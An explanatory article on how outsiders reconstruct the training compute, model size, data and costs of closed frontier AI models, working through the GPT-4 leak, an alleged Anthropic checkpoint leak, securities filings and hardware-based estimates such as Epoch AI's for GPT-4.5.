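# How outsiders reconstruct the training of closed frontier AI models, and how often they are wrong

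## What there is to reconstruct, and what developers withhold

Most of the best-known AI models are closed. Anyone can use OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send text to the model and get text back), but the companies do not publish the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. They also mostly do not disclose how much computation the training took, how large the model is, what text it was trained on, or what they did to it afterwards.

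Outsiders still need to know how closed models were trained. A regulator may have to decide whether a rule applies to a model, and a publisher may suspect that a developer trained on its books. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) argues more generally that anyone who wants to know how fast AI could advance has to know how much of its progress came from putting more computation into training and how much from better methods. The two face very different limits, because chip factories, power plants and grid connections can take years to build, whereas better methods need none of them. Nobody can separate the two contributions without figures for training.

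An outside estimate is a figure or claim about a model's training that someone reached without the developer's records. Occasionally the developer later states the fact, or its records show it, and readers can compare the estimate with this disclosed value to see how far off it was.

### Five unknowns

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Large totals are written with exponents, so 1e26 FLOP means 10 to the power 26 operations.

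Model size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in a model. For many models this can mean either of two counts, because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only some of the model's parts. The total count includes every parameter, and the smaller active count includes only those used on any one piece.

Investigators have to work out separately how much training data there was and what was in it. The amount is measured in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The contents are harder to summarise, because an investigator might want to know the mix of languages or whether the data included a particular novel.

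The training method covers what the developer did and in what order. The model first learns to predict text from a large corpus, a stage called pretraining. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs over others.

The last unknown is whether the model was derived from another one. A company may start from weights that someone else trained, or it may train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Either way, part of the model's true cost and origin lies in the other model's training.

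Some of these unknowns are quantities, such as compute, model size and token counts, so an estimate can be nearly right. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given book was in the training data or whether one company distilled another's model. A wrong answer to one of these is either a false accusation or a missed case.

### From parameters and tokens to compute

One rule relates three of the quantities, and outside estimates routinely use it. The derivation below follows *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models.

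A layer that connects N inputs to M outputs has N × M connections, each with its own parameter. To process one token, the computer multiplies each input by the parameter on each of its connections and adds the result to a running sum. Each parameter therefore requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Over all the layers, a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction is a little better. This takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, because each layer now requires two calculations of the same size: one for how the error depends on the layer's parameters, one for how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs in turn. So the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the sum is 6:

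**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

If the developer runs through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

For example, Meta disclosed both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights it released in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, all active for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8e25 FLOP.

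Outsiders can also use the rule to estimate training tokens from compute and parameter count. Suppose a leak puts a closed model's training compute at 1e26 FLOP and its price suggests 200 billion active parameters. Dividing 1e26 by 6 × 200 billion gives roughly 83 trillion tokens. This figure adds no information beyond the two estimates used to calculate it. If the compute figure is right but the parameter guess is half the true value, the token figure will be twice the true value.

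The worst mistake in applying the formula is probably using total parameters instead of active ones. For a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion total parameters and 100 billion active, that alone makes the answer ten times too large. Including the table that turns words into vectors also inflates the answer, though by less, because the table holds parameters but requires almost no arithmetic: the computer only looks entries up. The formula underestimates the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a passage, because part of that computation grows with the length of the passage and isn't tied to any parameter. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, because the model uses many forward passes to write attempts, and the developer may train on only some of them.

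Compute estimates also depend on what is counted. Some sources count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, so estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI's main compute figure includes the training of any pretrained model that the developer built on, but Epoch AI lists later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. These figures leave out the experiments that came before the final run. IBM has said that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $2 million went to the final pretraining run, so even a perfect estimate of that run would cover only about a fifth of what IBM spent.

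### What developers publish

OpenAI became explicit about withholding training details in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes the report's statement that it gives no details of the model's size or architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. These are nearly all the unknowns listed above. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Google's PaLM 2 paper, published the same year, also withheld the model's size and architecture.

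The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of AI companies by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest measurement of what has happened since. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each a specific thing a company might disclose about its flagship model. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before.

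I would be a mistake to read that drop as 17 points' worth of new secrecy.

Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, only 9 carried over unchanged, and several of the rest became stricter. Even so, some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6.00e23 FLOP) in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 74% of the companies the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised questions.

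For reconstructing a training run, four of the indicator groups behind the overall score matter more than the score itself. The table gives the share of indicators each company met.

| Company and model | How it acquired data | Size and make-up of data | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
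| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 (open weights) | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Five companies gave the size of their training data, and four of those five release their weights. Companies disclosed more about their methods. Roughly half, including OpenAI and Anthropic, described their training stages and objectives. Seven said which models their own model derives from. Wan and colleagues also note that developers say the least about compute for the models that probably used the most, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

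Wan and colleagues give two reasons why developers withhold information about data and compute. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies have invested so much in computing that the details look like a competitive secret. They also argue that a company can choose to disclose both, since IBM met every indicator on data and compute. That is true, but IBM had less to lose because its rivals are not racing to copy a $10 million model.

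The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, and the systems on sale in late 2026 are several generations newer. Disclosure of compute, at least, has not improved. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, checked a timeline of the leading models and found that developers had not reported training compute for any of them. Almost all of the models from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie points out that the companies have these figures, because they need them for reports to regulators.

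Developers have recently begun to publish their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that this gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Within two weeks, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier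 labs* had included a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among uses.

These disclosures would have been surprising a year before, but a loss curve shows only the result of training. More compute, better data and a better design all lower the loss, and the curve alone does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also tested its models on text from its own private codebase, so outsiders cannot run other models on the same test for comparison. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it gives no information about that stage either.

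### Errors as factors

Averaging percentage errors would reward outsiders for guessing low. Suppose a developer discloses that it used 4e25 FLOP to train a model, and two outsiders had estimated 2e25 and 8e25. Both were off by a factor of two, but the low estimate has a 50% error and the high one a 100% error. The gap grows with larger misses, because no underestimate can be off by as much as 100%. An estimate a thousand times too low is off by 99.9%, while one a thousand times too high is off by 99,900%.

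The factor error avoids this by dividing the larger of the estimate and the disclosed value by the smaller. Both outsiders above score 2, and a perfect estimate scores 1.

Expressing errors as factors also suits these estimates because they are calculated by multiplication. If the parameter count is too high by a factor of 2 and the token count by a factor of 3, the compute figure is too high by a factor of 6. If one is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel and leave the figure off by a factor of 1.5. When the two uncertainties are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the likely spread lies between these two extremes. Its logarithm is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of the two factors, which gives a spread of about 3.7 for factors of 2 and 3.

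An estimate should therefore come with a range, usually a 90% interval. If the estimator judges uncertainty well, about nine in ten such intervals will contain the true value. Epoch AI gives its entries a range of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on how much its staff had to assume. For a central estimate of 1e26 FLOP, a factor of 3 gives a range of about 3.3e25 to 3e26. A factor of 31 gives a range of 3.2e24 to 3.1e27, the top of which is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 has this widest range because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

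About two in twenty 90% intervals should miss the true value, so one miss does not discredit the set. Ten misses would mean that the estimator was overconfident. This test assumes that the errors are independent, but often they are not. If all twenty estimates rely on the same bad guess about how efficiently companies use their chips, they can all miss.

These estimates draw on several kinds of evidence. Some is testimony, such as leaks, press reports, court papers and filings to investors. Some concerns how many chips a company had, how long it ran them and what it paid. Paying customers can gather more by using the product, since a model's price, speed, test scores and recall of obscure facts all give clues to its size. Certain APIs also reveal log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. These can expose the model's internal dimensions,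 as can its response times. Investigators also study the text a model produces. In fingerprinting, they compare patterns in a model's behaviour to identify it or the model it came from. In membership inference, they try to tell whether a given text was in the training data, for example by testing whether the model treats a passage as familiar.

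## Collecting and grading leaks, press reports and company filings

Investigators usually begin with what others have said about a model, because one good document can settle a question that months of measurement would leave open. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the sources are rumours among engineers, a paywalled newsletter, many reposts of it, remarks by chip executives and a denial from OpenAI's chief executive. Much of this material repeats other material, and some of it is wrong.

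### How to grade a claim

The procedure has five steps:

1. Trace the figure to its first appearance.
2. Ask who could have known it, and what they stood to gain by saying it.
3. Count independent sources and ignore repetitions.
4. Test whether the numbers fit one another.
5. Write down what would refute the claim.

The first step is to trace a figure to its source, because figures change as people copy them. On 10 July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), a long account of GPT-4's training that gave the model 1.8 trillion parameters. A day later the headline of LongPort's *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023), a summary on an investing app, gave it 18 trillion. The text under the headline put GPT-4 at more than ten times the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so a careful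 reader could have caught the error from that page alone. Researchers also copy numbers carelessly. In 2023 a team at Microsoft withdrew a paper because the size it listed for GPT-3.5 Turbo came from a press article.

A source's role affects what they can know. A chip supplier may know how many chips a developer bought but not how many parameters the model has. A customer with early access may hold the weights but know nothing about the training data. The date of a claim also matters, because anyone who describes a model before its training has finished is making a forecast.

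People who repeat the same leak may not be independent sources. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) called the rumour credible, partly because other AI experts backed it. One of them, Soumith Chintala, a founder of the programming framework PyTorch, wrote that he might have heard the same and guessed that "info like this is passed around". If Hotz and Chintala heard it from the same chain of acquaintances, they count as one source. Patel and Wong cite "many sources" but name none, so nobody outside SemiAnalysis can tell whether their information came through that chain too.

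An investigator should decide early what would count against a claim, because mismatches are easy to explain away one at a time. Evidence against a claim about GPT-4 would include a court exhibit with a very different chip count or a measurement pointing to a much smaller model.

The result can receive one of four grades. Each figure in a leak needs its own grade, because a source may know the number of chips but guess the cost.

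| Grade | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The developer states the fact, or a securities filing or sworn record contains it |
| Probable | The source could have known, the numbers fit, and someone with separate access has said something similar |
| Unsupported | The claim may be true, but nobody can identify the source or check the evidence |
| Rejected | Known facts contradict the claim, or someone who would know has denied it and nothing else supports it |

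### The GPT-4 leak

Patel and Wong put their detailed figures behind a paywall, but copies soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin. Most people who quote the figures are therefore relying on leaked copies of a report that was itself based on leaked information. According to The Decoder, the copies described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, divided into 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with every token passing through two experts. OpenAI reportedly trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4* gives the hardware as about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days. The copies also put the active parameters at about 280 billion.

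These numbers allow two calculations of the training compute. One uses the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

**6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP**

The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training at the time. Ninety-five days is about 8.2 million seconds, and the copies gave a utilisation of 32% to 36%. Taking the middle of that range:

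**25,000 × 312 trillion × 8.2 million × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP**

The leaked utilisation figure adds no evidence of its own, because utilisation is by definition the training compute divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed. Dividing the 2.18e25 FLOP from the first calculation by the peak output of 25,000 A100s gives 32% for a 100-day run and 36% for a 90-day run, which is exactly the leaked range. The match would be impressive if separate people had leaked the separate numbers. It doesn't suggest forgery, since an OpenAI engineer would have worked out utilisation in the same way.

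A fairer test takes the utilisation from an independent source. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large training runs. At those rates, the hardware described in the leak could have delivered between 1.8e25 FLOP (90 days at 30%) and 3.4e25 FLOP (100 days at 50%), and the figure calculated from parameters and tokens falls within that range. The test would have caught a leak with half as many chips, or one with twice as many active parameters, but not one invented by someone who knew both formulas and picked numbers to suit them.

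The $63 million cost is probably another derived figure, not a record of what OpenAI paid. Running 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days uses 54 to 60 million chip-hours, so $63 million works out to a little more than $1 per chip-hour. The copies stated a price of about $1 per chip-hour as an assumption. In April 2023, when someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more. He may have been counting experiments and staff as well as the final run.

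The parameter counts are more consistent. Two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion, which leaves about 58 billion of the 280 billion for the parts of the model that every token uses. Adding the same 58 billion to all 16 experts gives 1.83 trillion, in line with the stated total. Hotz's version, with eight experts of 220 billion, comes to 1.76 trillion. His 220 billion is also almost exactly the size of two 111-billion experts, the number that SemiAnalysis said each token passes through. The two accounts look more like versions of the same information, one more garbled than the other, than like independent discoveries. A source who has seen part of a design, or heard it described, can be right about the total but wrong about how it is divided among the experts.

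Patel and Wong also argued from evidence that anyone could check. A model has to load all its active parameters from memory to write each token. They calculated that even eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips could not do this at reading speed for a dense model (one in which every parameter is active) with a trillion parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at that speed on older chips for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, so they concluded that only some of GPT-4's parameters were active at a time. This follows if GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, which they assumed. A dense model of 200 or 300 billion parameters could have been just as fast, so the speed limits the number of active parameters but is weak evidence of the total.

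The best later support came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in a March 2024 keynote that OpenAI's state-of-the-art model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. He added that training a model of that size had taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation and would take 90 days on 8,000 of the newer Hopper chips. At 35% utilisation, the Hopper figures also give 2.2e25 FLOP. Nvidia made the chips and worked closely with OpenAI, so Huang could have known. But he didn't name GPT-4, and he may have been repeating the SemiAnalysis figures, which had been public for eight months.

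This evidence makes the total of 1.8 trillion parameters probable. The training compute figure is also probable, but the evidence for it is weaker because nobody with separate access to the information has spoken publicly about the 13 trillion training tokens. Epoch AI is more cautious and allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction for GPT-4.

### The 100-trillion rumour, and what sources stand to gain

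Well before any of this, many people believed that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. The number goes back to August 2021, when Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that he had it from talking to OpenAI and that the model was several years away. By early 2023, people were repeating the number without that caveat and sharing a chart that showed GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous circle for GPT-4. Altman called the chart "complete bullshit" in an interview that January.

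Feldman's claim did better on some steps than many rumours do, because it had a named source who had dealt with OpenAI. But he was the only source, he was describing a plan, and he had something to sell. Cerebras was announcing technology for models of up to 120 trillion parameters, and customers who expected models to grow that large would have more reason to buy it.

Arithmetic would have raised doubts as well. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on only the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3, needs 1.8e26 FLOP. At 34% utilisation, this training would take about two years on the 25,000 chips in the later leak. With 13 trillion tokens, it would take more than 90 years. A mixture of experts could need far less compute, so the calculation does not rule out every model of that size, but anyone repeating the number needed to say which kind of model they meant. Altman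 denied the claim and no independent evidence supported it, which is enough to reject it.

Claims from rivals and their suppliers need closer checking because these sources have motives of their own, but people with an interest in a fact are often the ones who bother to find it out. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that sold training data to American developers, told CNBC that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100 chips and could not talk about them because of export controls. If true, this would have made DeepSeek's cheap and capable models look less remarkable and the controls look badly enforced. SemiAnalysis then estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips from the whole Hopper family, of which only about 10,000 were H100s. Many of the others were versions that Nvidia had weakened for sale in China. Wang may have had the right total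 but wrongly described all the chips as H100s.

### Leaked weights

Sometimes the model itself leaks. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. People who ran it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, a closed model from the French company Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He wrote that an employee of an early customer had released a compressed copy of an old Mistral model, which the company had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

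Outsiders could test miqu's weights, and Mistral then settled the question. Mensch's statement also identified the model Mistral had started from, which outsiders could not have worked out from the parameter count. But he called miqu an old model, so its confirmed size is only a clue to the size of whatever Mistral was selling by then.

The alleged Anthropic leak of November 2026 is a much weaker case. An anonymous account, burner22, posted what it described as a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) from Anthropic's next large model, codenamed Numbat. The description, *numbat*, claimed about 14 trillion parameters and 1,224 experts, stored in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes, but Hugging Face's counter on the same page showed 6.8 trillion parameters.

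That mismatch probably has an innocent explanation. According to burner22, the weights are in a compressed format that uses 4 bits for each, so every byte holds two. If the counter treats each byte as one parameter, the true count is twice 6.8 trillion, or 13.6 trillion. The file size gives nearly the same answer. The format adds a one-byte scaling factor for every 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight, and 7.72 terabytes at 4.5 bits each is 13.7 trillion weights. The files would therefore be about the right size for a 14-trillion-parameter model, though files full of random numbers could be the same size.

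burner22 offered several reasons to believe the claim, and none of them separates a real checkpoint from a good fake. One is that the name Numbat appears in leaked Anthropic source code. It does, but the whole world could read that code from 31 March 2026, when a security researcher noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the source of its programming tool Claude Code. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* listed Numbat among the internal names in it. burner22 also argued that the design is what one would expect of Anthropic's next model, which is what a forger would aim for. The remaining argument is that the files are internally consistent, down to the way each scaling factor matches its block of weights. Ordinary conversion software would produce that consistency from any set of numbers, trained or not.

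The dates also seem to conflict. The Deep Dive described Numbat in March as an unreleased model in pre-launch testing, which normally comes after pretraining, whereas burner22 described a run that was still in pretraining. This counts only slightly against the claim, because people can also misread what a label refers to in a genuine leak. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that some internal source code had leaked, yet The Deep Dive took the codename Capybara to mean a variant of Claude 4.6, while Fortune, which had obtained a draft blog post from an earlier leak, reported it as another name for the new model Mythos.

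A proper test of the Numbat files would be to run them. Few people could, because holding the weights alone takes about 85 of Amazon's AI chips, by burner22's estimate. An easier check might need only the file containing the table that turns words into vectors. In a trained model, related words have similar vectors, a pattern that random numbers would not show. A forger could copy the table from an open model, but investigators could check for that. The evidence burner22 gave does not support the claim.

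### Filings and court records

Securities filings deserve more trust because a false one is expensive. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company and the people who signed the statement if it contains a material falsehood when it takes effect. Witnesses in court face similar pressure to tell the truth, since lying under oath is a crime.

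The net loss in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October, is a confirmed figure, but it reveals almost nothing about the cost of training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported the loss as $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that it came from an accounting rule, which required Anthropic to revalue notes it had issued to investors as the company's value rose. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

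The filing is more useful on Anthropic's compute costs, which it lists beside revenue for each quarter from the start of 2025 to the middle of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charts these figures. An investigator can use the quarterly costs as a ceiling on what the company spent on any training run in that period. Anthropic has also committed itself to about $800 billion of computing, but this is for future capacity, so it is poor evidence about models that already exist.

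Facts about a company can also appear in another company's filing. In June 2026, while Anthropic's draft was still confidential, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pieced together the company's finances from public sources. One item was a contract, disclosed in SpaceX's filing, under which Anthropic reportedly paid xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. Investigators therefore have reason to read the filings of a developer's landlords, chip suppliers and cloud providers as well as its own.

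The newsletter edition, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record*, disclosed that Augment or its affiliates held a position in Anthropic, so they stood to gain if readers thought well of the company. One of its figures, a press report of $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue, is nonetheless consistent with the total that Nolan took from the S-1, if that total covers the first half of the year. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Adding the first quarter gives $16.4 billion, within 1% of Nolan's total.

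Analysts disagree about how much weight to give financial figures that reach the public outside a filing. When OpenAI submitted its own draft registration in June 2026, it said, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*. The same month, the writer Ed Zitron reported the company's audited accounts for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* therefore labels them "reported, not filed". AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* is stricter and treats any number that exists only in press reports as unknown. That rule would exclude the GPT-4 leak and nearly everything else in this field. The Cape Fear label seems more useful because it keeps the number and records its source, and audited accounts that a second newsroom has checked are at least probably accurate.

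AllMind also explains when a probable figure may become a confirmed one. A company that files confidentially must publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Investigators can then compare the drafts to see what the company added or removed.

The OpenAI accounts show how much good financial evidence can reveal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reported spending of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), reported that about $19 billion of the spending went to research and development. 财联社 gives a net loss of about $39 billion and Cape Fear Advisors gives one of $60.4 billion, but the smaller figure covers only the loss attributable to OpenAI itself. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of the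 $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. OpenAI also shares revenue with Microsoft, so not all of that money bought computing.

Court records can be more specific than securities filings, because lawyers can demand emails, contracts and other internal documents that securities rules don't require companies to disclose. Court records have shown how some developers obtained books for training. A reader has to check what kind of record it is, because a complaint contains one side's allegations, and testimony about what a colleague said is hearsay. Judges also let companies black out trade secrets, which could easily include a parameter count or a list of data sources.

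Securities law also requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, but none of its rules specifically require the number of parameters, tokens or FLOP behind a model. Investigators get spending figures instead. OpenAI's $19 billion paid for salaries, abandoned experiments and work on every model it was developing that year, so any one training run cost less than that, by an unknown amount.

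## Estimating training compute from chips, time, money and test scores

A ceiling of $19 billion is little use for estimating the compute used to train one model. For a closer estimate, Epoch AI can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, count the operations that the model's design and data require, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

Epoch AI counts operations when it has enough information, because the chip method usually involves guessing utilisation. It rarely has enough for closed models, since the developer has published neither a parameter count nor a token count. Chips and time are easier to learn about, because reporters hear of large orders and a building full of chips is hard to hide. Test scores are mostly a fallback, though they can supplement other evidence. Epoch AI combined them with hardware details to estimate that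 Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5e25 FLOP to train.

### Chips, time and money

The chip method is the multiplication that served above to test the GPT-4 leak:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation**

ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020, makes a short example. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip, and a chip-day is one chip running for one day, so this could mean 100 chips for 25 days or 250 chips for ten. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%:

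**2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP**

OpenAI supplied only the chip-days, not the number format, which is how many bits the chips used to store each number. Chips run faster with fewer bits. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company in 2020 would probably have used them. A V100 peaks at about 16 trillion FLOP per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so assuming 32 bits would have made the estimate roughly an eighth as large. The guess about utilisation is safer. If utilisation is within the usual range of 30% to 50%, assuming 40% gives an error of at most a third.

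The number format can still cause errors with newer chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip behind many models of 2024 and 2025, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the number and does not apply to most uses. Anyone who uses the 8-bit sparse figure for a run in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity will overestimate the compute fourfold.

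If the developer has mentioned a cost, an investigator can divide it by the price of renting a chip for an hour to get the chip-hours. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, the run used about 2.1e25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, which seems about right given how vague Anthropic's figure is. For Mistral Large, Epoch divided a known training cost by the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider. This method goes wrong when the developer pays less than the market price, or when its figure includes salaries and experiments.

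### Counting the operations

The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token is a shortcut for a longer method, in which Epoch AI counts the operations in each layer and adds them up. For the original transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, a forward pass takes 3.1e8 FLOP per token. Including the backward pass triples that. The developers trained the model for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total comes to about 7.0e18 FLOP.

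With the model's 213 million parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6e18 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 1.4. Nearly all the gap comes from the 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into vectors. Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8e18 FLOP. These tables are a much smaller share of a frontier model's parameters, so the shortcut's error is negligible compared with any error in the parameter and token counts.

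For closed models, those counts usually come from a leak. The GPT-4 leak contained both counts, but Epoch AI calculated its own figure for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, from the hardware and the length of the run.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cost of its final training run from the hardware, because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations. It gave each input a range, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

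| Input | Low | High | Geometric midpoint | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 | The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 | Market prices of about $2 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the low value times the high one. It is the same factor away from both, which suits inputs whose errors multiply. Using the midpoints:

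**63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million**

Multiplying the three low values together, and then the three high ones, gives a range of about $130 million to $1.2 billion, which is much wider than the ranges of the inputs. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at or below their low values is one in a thousand. A small cluster would usually come with a middling price or a fairly long run, and the errors would partly cancel.

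The number of chips could be off by a factor of 1.58 in either direction, the number of days by 1.35 and the price by 1.41. Multiplying these factors gives the factor of 3 used for the wide range. Treating the errors as independent and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of only 1.9, or a range of roughly $205 million to $750 million. This is an 80% interval, as are the input ranges. The wide range would be about a 97% interval, and a 90% interval would run from about $170 million to $900 million.

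The inputs are probably not quite independent. If OpenAI had planned a fixed amount of training, a smaller cluster would have had to run for longer, and the true range would be narrower still. A mistake about the cluster could matter more. The chip estimate relies on one site, Goodyear, but Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in an OpenAI video that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" (transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*). If Goodyear had only two-thirds of the chips, the central estimate would rise to about $590 million. Tootoonchian may have been counting separate buildings at Goodyear as separate clusters, in which case the estimate would not change.

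The midpoints of the same hardware figures imply 185 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak 16-bit throughput and 30% to 50% utilisation, that gives a training compute of 2.0e26 to 3.3e26 FLOP. The midpoint, about 2.5e26, is roughly twelve times the estimate for GPT-4.

### Data centres, power and chip deliveries

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most large AI data centres remove it with equipment outside the building or on the roof. Epoch AI buys satellite images, identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then converts the count into megawatts. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling water flow listed in a permit works out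 to about 212 megawatts.

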